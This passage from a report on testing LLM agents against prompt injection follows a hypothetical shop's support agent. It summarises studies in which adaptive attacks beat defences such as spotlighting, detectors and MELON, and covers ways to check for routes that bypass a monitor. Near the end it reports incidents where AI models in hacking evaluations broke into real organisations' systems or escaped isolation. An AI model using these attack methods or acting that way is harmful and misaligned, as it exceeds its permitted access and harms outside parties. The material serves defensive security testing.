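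The amount of evidence needed depends on how much worse it would be to release a risky agent than to delay an acceptable one. If release would be 100 times as harmful and the team starts from even odds, Kaur calculates that the test results must be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable agent as from a risky one, a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 9,204 prompts without a failure if a risky agent fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. It takes only three unsuccessful attack campaigns if a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a risky agent and 10% against an acceptable one. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the results are reliable only if the assumed rates are accurate.

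Passing a test is no evidence against a flaw in a part of the system that the test doesn't exercise, because the test will pass whether the flaw is there or not. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides agents into seven layers, including memory and tool execution, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, blocking a thousand refund calls doesn't show that the shop's memory store keeps its source labels. Among 116 papers, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, though the benchmark of delayed attacks by Li and colleagues is an exception.

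### Attackers who know the defence

A pass means little when the attacker is weak, because q_risky is then low. Many published tests have used weak attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original tests, and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time.

In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes some wordings, sees how the system responds and revises the most promising ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the best wordings so far. In another, reinforcement learning trains a model to write better attacks. A third uses the target model's internal calculations, and the fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful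 attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring.

These are the results of the automated search against the defences meant for agents:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
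| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows how MELON works |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that sandwiching would withstand an attacker who planned for it, and the newer result from Nasr and colleagues supports that doubt. Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompting defences and those that worked without them.

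MELON's result shows how knowing about a defence helps an attacker. MELON assumes that an injected instruction will cause the same tool call whether or not the user's request is present. The search found attacks that broke this assumption by chance, with no information about MELON. Once the attacking model had a description of MELON, it learned to write instructions that caused the tool call in the real run but not in the run without the user's request.

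Human participants did better than the automated search. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, they collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. This gives a rough value for the number that Kaur says almost nobody reports. Suppose the shop's agent is equally likely to be breakable in the way those systems were or not breakable at all. A search that finds nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.31, because it misses 31% of the breakable systems, and would lower the probability that the agent is breakable from 50% to 24%. Fixed attacks had succeeded in none of the scenarios that the human participants attacked, so passing those attacks would have left the probability at 50%. The estimate depends on the shop's agent resembling the systems in the subset, but it suggests that changing the attacker can matter more than adding thousands of runs.

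Most organizations can't recruit hundreds of competing attackers, but larger bodies can pool the effort. In the research described in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers, drawing on a public contest of this kind.

The success rates in the table don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in production. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the search against detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. A seller who posts a review and waits to see whether money arrives gets much less feedback. The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken but didn't measure how hard it was to break. They also warn against comparing the numbers across defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the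 best of the detectors. All 12 defences rely on how a model behaves or judges text, and the study didn't include a reference monitor or a design like CaMeL.

### Attacks tuned to one model

An attack can also fail because the attacker prepared it for a different target. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for attack wordings that work on many tasks. It keeps a pool of wordings, uses a small language model to shorten, expand, rephrase or combine them, and tries the results on the agent. A wording scores well if it often succeeds, and it gets a bonus for succeeding on tasks where earlier wordings failed.

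To find out whether the attacks carried over to new tasks, the researchers split AgentDojo's tasks at random. They tuned the wordings against o3-mini on 142 tasks and tested the best five on another 173. These are success rates on the new tasks:

| Model | AgentDojo's handwritten attacks | Attacks tuned on o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
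| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The success rate against o3-mini was 71% on the tasks used for tuning, so the attacks were only slightly less successful when the tasks changed. This is good evidence that they transfer between tasks, although both sets of tasks come from the same four settings and mock tools. The attacks transferred less reliably between models, and the tuned ones did worse than the handwritten ones against GPT-4o and Claude. A tester who ran the attacks that worked on o3-mini against GPT-4o might conclude that GPT-4o was three times as secure, even though nobody had tuned attacks against it. All four models are now old, but a shop would make the same mistake if it reused last year's successful attacks to approve this year's model.

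Wang and colleagues also describe a case in what they call a real-world environment, a local copy of a benchmark shopping site built on e-commerce software that many real shops use. They put one of the generated attacks in a customer review, posted from an ordinary customer account. A web agent reading reviews of screen protectors followed it to an address the attacker had chosen. The experiment supports the claim that a review written through the normal form can redirect an agent, which is close to the kettle shop's main worry. It gives no success rate and no evidence about a live site, where the operator may filter reviews or the agent may see only a few of them.

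### An adaptive test of architectural defences

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) included two defences that put structure around the model, CaMeL and DRIFT. DRIFT writes a plan and a checklist of expected parameters before the agent reads any outside data. It then checks each tool call against them, using a model to judge calls that aren't in the plan.

The tool MetaPI turns ordinary tests of an agent's ability into security tests. It records a run without an attack, finds the text that an outsider could have written, and chooses a goal for the attacker. A language model then writes an attack and revises it based on the agent's responses, for up to 12 rounds. MetaPI tries the final attack in a complete new run. The goal must be something that the author of the text has no authority to do. In the kettle shop, a seller may raise the price of his own kettle, so that wouldn't count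 as an attack, but using the text of his listing to change where a refund goes would.

From 150 tasks in three benchmarks, the tool produced 183 attacks. The benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, AppWorld, gave these results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% |
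| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% |

CaMeL's zero attack success rate in this test does little to strengthen or weaken the case for its design. Wang and colleagues caution against crediting the design for the result. They chose where to place the attacks by watching an ordinary agent, but CaMeL works through tasks differently, so many of its runs never reached those places. When a run did, the connecting software could pass the model the original data instead of the altered text. The percentages are consistent with a total of 48 attacks, and even if all 48 had reached the model, zero successes would leave an upper bound of about 6% on the true success rate. CaMeL also scored 0% on ordinary command-line tasks in another of the benchmarks, so its zero attack success rate there is even weaker evidence.

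The DRIFT result is more informative, though the 22.9% is hard to interpret. For most attacks, the oracle counts a harmful tool call as soon as the agent requests it, whether or not the call goes through. Some of DRIFT's recorded failures may therefore be calls that it blocked. But the researchers also describe a run in which DRIFT's checklist accepted a harmful call and the call succeeded, so this version of DRIFT can let a harmful call through. They found several possible causes in the code. DRIFT skips the check on any parameter whose value it couldn't know in advance, such as a recipient named in a file. It accepts partial matches for values it knows. If its model approves a call outside the plan, it doesn't restrict that call's parameters. A programmer can repair some of these faults, and a scripted test can then confirm that the repair works.

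On AppWorld, attacks that changed a detail of an action the task already required, such as the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. A tool filter can't stop such a change.

Sandwiching appears to do much better here than in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, with an attack success rate of 20.8% instead of more than 95%. The tasks and models differ, but the attacks probably also explain part of the gap. MetaPI can give its attacking model a description of the defence, but the main comparison ran one fixed set of attacks against every defence. Those attacks were adapted to the task and the agent but not necessarily to sandwiching, so 20.8% is better read as a minimum attack success rate.

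The tool generates each attack for a specific task, so MetaPI's results, unlike AgentVigil's, provide no evidence that an attack works on other tasks. They also provide no evidence about real sites, because every run used a benchmark environment and synthetic data. The results also come from single runs. The shop could still use the same method in its own test environment to generate attacks for its own reviews and refund tool.

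### When two attack success rates can be compared

Suppose the kettle shop wants to choose between two designs for its support agent and has an attack success rate for each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce forbidden text, but the conditions apply equally to agents.

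In one example, Chouldechova and colleagues compare two jailbreak methods with published success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if the best one was harmful. The second got one response per request. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since even a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds 98% of the time over 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. AgentVigil's 65% also allows several tries per task, because it counts a task as broken if any of the five wordings succeeded.

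The number of attempts can determine which of the shop's designs looks safer. Suppose design A has a warning in the prompt, and each attack has an independent 10% chance of working. Design B has no warning, so its model follows every injected instruction, but a monitor blocks all but 15 of the attacker's 100 possible goals.

| Attempts at each goal | Goals achieved, design A | Goals achieved, design B |
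|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 15% |

A looks better when the attacker gets one attempt, but B is far better against anyone willing to try five times. With B, the shop can also see which 15 goals its policy still allows. Before it compares the numbers, the shop has to decide which attacker it is worried about and give that attacker the same number of attempts against both designs.

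A comparison of two agent designs, A and B, also has to put the same effort into attacking each. If both face the same list of attacks, and that list came from earlier tests of A, B will look more secure than it is, much as GPT-4o did against attacks tuned on o3-mini. A fairer comparison gives the attacker the same time and information to prepare a new attack on each design.

The test would lack measurement validity if the oracle counted every refund call the model proposes, because B would then score 100% however good its monitor is. Counting money paid to the attacker's card instead would credit the monitor for the refunds it blocks. The shop should also compare each design's rate with that design's clean runs, because the two designs may make different mistakes even without an attack.

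An imperfect judge causes a subtler problem. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%. In the kettle shop, a language model reading transcripts might well treat the designs differently, since B's transcripts would be full of refund calls followed by error messages. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. The shop would have to check a sample of the judge's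 verdicts for each design separately, or use code instead of a judge.

Even a fair comparison may need more runs than the shop expects. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. But by Kaur's calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system that fails at 1% and one that fails at 0.5% takes about 3,700 independent prompts for each. When both designs seldom fail, the shop will often learn more by examining how each failure happened than by comparing the totals.

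## Carrying a result over to a production system

Testers gave the kettle shop's support agent invented customers, an empty memory store and six mock tools for looking up orders, reading reviews, tracking parcels, issuing refunds, sending email and saving notes. The agent passed the test, with no forbidden refund or email going through in 200 attacks. The shop now has to decide how far this result applies to an agent with real customers and a real payment service.

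The result describes 200 runs in one environment. Applying it to the live agent requires several assumptions, which the shop can write down and check one at a time. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) provides a framework for this. It is mainly for robots, vehicles and industrial controllers, but one of its examples is an agent that uses software tools.

### The parts of a test and the assumptions behind it

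Singh and colleagues describe a test environment as a set of eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R):

| Symbol | Part | In the shop's test |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The production model and harness, with a copy of the monitor |
| E | Environment | Invented customers, six mock tools, an empty memory store |
| B | Boundary | Network rules that keep the test away from real customers and payments |
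| C | What the testers can vary | Customers' messages and the text of reviews |
| M | Measurement | The logs and the oracle |
| I | Intervention | A way to stop a run |
| A | Saved evidence | Software versions, logs and the results of every run |
| R | Residual risk | Whatever remains untested or uncontained |

The framework separates the property that the testers measured from the claim they want to make about deployment. The shop measured that none of 200 runs paid a wrong card or emailed out a customer's details. It wants to claim that the live agent won't do these things either. Six kinds of assumption connect the two:

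- Fidelity: the parts of the test that matter to the claim behave as they do in production. For a claim about the model, a review has to reach it at the same place in the prompt and with the same label.
- Coverage: the runs include the events and attackers that the claim is about. Because each run began with an empty memory store, none tested a false note saved in an earlier session.
- Observability: the records show what the claim depends on, such as whether the model read the poisoned review and whether the refund tool ran.
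- Containment: the test can't do serious harm outside its boundary.
- Transfer: the shop has some reason to expect similar results in production, preferably from trying the same attacks in both settings.
- Governance: somebody is responsible for reviewing the records and deciding what they justify. A report that leaves out failed runs can mislead even if every record in it is genuine.

If the assumptions are written down, testers can use a later failure to identify which one was wrong. If the live agent pays a thief because of a note it saved a month earlier, the assumption about coverage was wrong, and repeating the original 200 attacks won't fix that.

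### A claim limited by its weakest evidence

Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions, including reproducibility, network realism, the quality of the simulated attacks and evidence of transfer. Some of the others, such as the realism of motors, don't matter to a shop. The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak, Absent and Unclear. Strong evidence consists of documented measurements that a reviewer can inspect. Moderate evidence is documented and plausible but not fully validated, and Weak evidence is partial or indirect.

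Each grade applies to a particular claim. For example, the shop's logs may be Strong evidence of what its mock refund tool did, while evidence of what the payment company will do is Absent.

The framework then limits each deployment claim D to the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs:

ℒ(D) = min e(d), taken over every dimension d in Rel(D).

Here e(d) is the grade on dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions where a failure alone would invalidate the argument for D. A grade of Unclear counts as Absent. Better evidence on any other dimension does not change the result, so the shop can use the rule to decide what to test next.

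In the tool-agent example, an agent does well in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools that track changes. Somebody concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. If the testers kept complete records and used fixed software versions, the evidence can be Strong on observability and reproducibility. But nothing shows that permission checks would limit what the agent can do with a real account, so the evidence on containment is Absent. If the tests also left out injected instructions and irreversible effects, the evidence on attacks and real consequences is Weak. The safety claim therefore gets the grade Absent. The testers can still claim that the agent completed these tasks with these tools.

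Adding 200 injection attacks, as the kettle shop did, could raise the grade for attacks, but the overall grade would stay at Absent until somebody tested the permission checks. It would then rise only to the next-lowest grade.

This is an easy case, because testing whether an agent completes tasks doesn't test its security. Singh and colleagues also assigned the grades by their own judgement and ran no new experiments. The example illustrates the rule but doesn't show that two reviewers would agree on the grades or that using the rule leads to better decisions.

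### Is the rule too strict?

The rule can seem too strict when two independent pieces of evidence support the same assumption. The kettle shop might search its code for programs that pay refunds without going through the monitor, and also compare the payment company's records with the monitor's log. If each method finds 80% of such bypasses and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A reviewer who graded each method Moderate and took the minimum would give no credit for the second method.

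That would misapply the rule, because neither method is necessary. If the code search proved worthless, the payment records would still support the claim. The two methods should get one joint grade for the assumption that no refund bypasses the monitor. Singh and colleagues designed their rule for necessary evidence and give none for overlapping evidence, so the reviewer has to judge how much the second method adds.

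Using both methods adds little if they miss the same bypasses. The shop may have based both on the same list of payment services. If one bypass in ten uses a service missing from that list, at least 10% of bypasses escape both methods. Singh and colleagues similarly warn about safety controls that share a sensor, a clock or a source of authority.

When assumptions must all be true, taking the minimum is generous. If five independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. The minimum can serve as an upper limit, because the chance that all the assumptions are true can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one is. Singh and colleagues say that the minimum isn't a probability of safety, and that a claim with only Strong grades can still be false.

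### What the 200 passes support

According to the shop's logs, the injected text reached the model in 160 of the 200 runs. In 24 of those, the model proposed a forbidden refund or email, and the monitor blocked it each time.

These 24 runs support the claim that a review can induce this model to propose a forbidden action. The claim carries over to production if the live agent uses the same model and reads reviews in the same way. The shop can check this by submitting one of the successful reviews through the normal review form for a test product. The claim would fail if the oracle had interpreted the logs incorrectly, or if production removed that kind of text before it reached the model. The passing runs don't rule out other flaws, because in 40 runs the attack never reached the model, and no run began with a poisoned memory.

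The test provides less evidence for the invariant claim that no forbidden refund can go through, which a single forbidden refund by any route would refute. The monitor could have failed on only 24 calls, so even if those calls were independent, it could still miss up to about 12% of similar calls. Scripted calls and a code review can provide much better evidence. The shop must then confirm that the conditions of the monitor's guarantee hold in production, especially that no refund can bypass the monitor.

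Singh and colleagues make a similar point about machines with a safety cut-out. The cut-out can make the controller's perception irrelevant to a safety claim, but only if the cut-out doesn't rely on that perception. The shop's monitor doesn't need the model's judgement when it compares a refund card with the payment record. If it instead compared the card with a summary the model wrote, an attacker who misled the model could also mislead the monitor.

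A comparative claim needs a second set of runs. If the testers repeat the 200 attacks without the monitor and 22 forbidden actions go through, they have good evidence that the monitor helps against these attacks. It will probably help in production too, because it only blocks actions, although an agent may try another route when blocked. Comparing two agents is harder. If one keeps notes between sessions and the other doesn't, testing with an empty memory store hides a risk that only the first agent has. The shop would need to repeat the comparison with a realistic store and prepare attacks for each agent. The comparison would be invalid if the testers had put more effort into attacking one agent than the other.

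The claim about the success rate carries over least well. If the 200 runs were independent, the lack of any successes would put the rate below about 1.5%, but only for the same mix of attacks. If 10% of real attacks come through the memory store, where the shop has no data, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. Before quoting a production rate, the shop would need to know what real attackers try and how often, and test each type of attack. Even then, the figure would no longer hold once attackers changed their methods. Until it has that information, the shop can report only that none of 200 specified attacks succeeded in its test.

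### Attacking the deployed agent in its own surroundings

The shop can remove some of these doubts by testing the agent it will deploy. In August 2026 Red Hat, a software company, introduced MiDojo, an open-source framework for doing this. Like AgentDojo, it pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. MiDojo leaves the agent unchanged and places fake tools between it and the real ones, so testers don't have to rebuild the agent's tools and data inside the framework, as AgentDojo requires. If the agent uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, MiDojo provides a stand-in for the tool server.

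Each fake tool can forward a call to the real tool, insert an attack into the response, record what the agent does, or do several of these. For example, the kettle agent could request real reviews, and MiDojo would add a hostile sentence to one of them. If the agent then tried to issue a refund, the fake refund tool could record the call without moving any money. Pandraju, Maniloff and colleagues explain in *MiDojo* that testers can also put the attack in the user's message or a data source. The framework grades the agent's actions and the resulting state, so it can detect an attack that doesn't show in the agent's reply.

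MiDojo scores security and task completion separately. It also checks whether the attack reached the agent, and marks the run "not applicable" if it didn't. Scored this way, the shop's 200 passes would become 160 passes and 40 "not applicable" runs. The shop should report both numbers.

However, a test that fakes a tool doesn't test the real one. If MiDojo records a refund without forwarding it, the test doesn't check the limits on the real payment key. If the monitor runs inside the tool server, the fake tool may replace the monitor too. Intercepting tool calls also doesn't test instruction files that the harness loads by itself.

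The attacks come from a library organised by a standard list of threats to agents. Red Hat keeps the library separate from the tests, so a team can add attacks without changing its tasks, but the ready-made attacks aren't adapted to the shop's defences. Red Hat says the agent doesn't know it is being tested, but a capable model might notice an implausible review. Neither description of MiDojo reports any test results.

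### Identical files and live accounts

An easier step is to use the same policy and permission files in the test as in production. The shop can check this by comparing the files' hashes, which are short codes computed from their contents that change when the contents change. Matching hashes show that the written rules are the same, but not that the rules are right or that the production program loads those files.

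The same rule can also have different effects in the test and in production. If a rule lets any administrator approve a large refund, there may be two people who can do so in the test and forty in production. The payment company also sets limits on the shop's key, and the shop's files may not record them.

The shop can check such limits by running the agent live on accounts it owns. GitInject and LivePI both used live execution to find faults that a mock could have hidden. But an account opened for a test has a short history and perhaps only one order, so it won't reveal problems caused by duplicate customers or years of old notes. A £1 refund may also go through where a £90 refund would trigger a fraud check.

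### Realism against isolation

Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that a production agent under attack will send emails or change memory as instructed. AWS recommends making test environments similar enough to production to give valid findings, but separate enough that attacks can't reach real resources. It suggests testing a separate copy of the agent with its own memory store, credentials and permission boundaries. Testers should also define in advance which systems they may attack, and use mock services where a valid result doesn't require a full connection.

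Each of these precautions removes something the shop may want to test. Using separate credentials protects the real payment account, but the test then can't show what the production key allows. A separate memory store keeps attacks away from customers, but it may lack the real notes that would compete with a false one.

AWS leaves testers to decide when a full connection is necessary, which depends on the claim they are testing. The shop doesn't need a real payment service to test whether a review makes the model propose a refund. To test whether the production key can pay a different card, it can make one small scripted payment to a card it owns, without the model.

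In July and August 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models had reached real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had also given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. In the case described by OpenAI (2026), by contrast, the models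 broke out of an environment that the company had isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, in a UK AI Security Institute test that gave the model internet access by design. Anthropic initially described its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. It later said that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and that it had added a deliberately misconfigured task to its tests.

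The incidents show that telling a model it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it. They don't show how often a support agent would cause similar harm, because these models had instructions to break into something. Before each series of tests, the kettle shop can run a script on the test machine that tries to reach an outside address, the real payment service and the production database. All three attempts should fail. If the test needs one of those connections, the shop can allow that one and watch the logs while the agent runs.

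Testers also have to be careful when forwarding calls to real tools. If MiDojo lets an agent under attack read real customer records, they have to block or capture any call that could send those records elsewhere.

### Checking production for ways around the monitor

A test environment can't show that production has no second route to the payment service. The safest arrangement is to give the payment key only to the monitor and cancel every other key. If an old returns script then stops working, that script had been bypassing the monitor.

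The shop can also compare the payment company's records with the monitor's log. Each refund should match one approval, with the same card and amount. If the payment company lists 1,312 refunds in a month and the monitor approved 1,309, at least three refunds have no matching approval. Staff may have issued them by hand, or the agent may have bypassed the monitor.

This comparison detects a bypass only after somebody has used it. It also can't show whether an approval was right, and store credit may not appear in the payment company's records.

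The shop can test each known route before an attacker uses it by sending a forbidden refund through it, using the shop's own card and a small amount. Singh and colleagues also ask for a record that the control was active during the run, because a correct monitor gives no protection if somebody has switched it off. These checks cover only the routes the shop knows about.

### Testing again after a change

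The evidence applies to the versions that the shop tested. Singh and colleagues recommend recording what triggered each new test and which claims the developer kept or withdrew afterwards. The shop can use such a record to avoid repeating everything after each change:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What the shop needs to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Scripted tests of the monitor, if its code and the tools are the same | How often the model obeys attacks, including attacks prepared for the new model, and how well it does ordinary tasks |
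| Tools | Tests of the checks on unchanged tools | Whether the monitor covers every action of the new tool, and whether outsiders can write text that the tool returns |
| Policy | Behavioural results, if the prompt and the actions available to the agent are the same | All scripted calls, including those that the old policy blocked |
| Platform or harness | Tests of the monitor's own logic, if that code is the same | Whether calls still pass through the monitor, what the credentials allow, how instructions load, and how the model responds |

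The scripted tests are cheap enough to run before every release. Behavioural tests cost more, but the shop needs to repeat them when the model changes, even if the supplier calls the change minor, because the old results are no longer reliable. If the supplier can update a hosted model without changing its name, the shop should also run a small fixed set of attacks regularly and investigate any sudden difference in the results. Passing that small set isn't enough to approve a new model.

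A production system can change without a release. The shop tested its agent with an empty memory store, but the memory store begins to fill with the first customer. After a month, the shop could copy the memory store into the test environment, replace the customers' details and repeat the attacks with some poisoned notes among the genuine ones.
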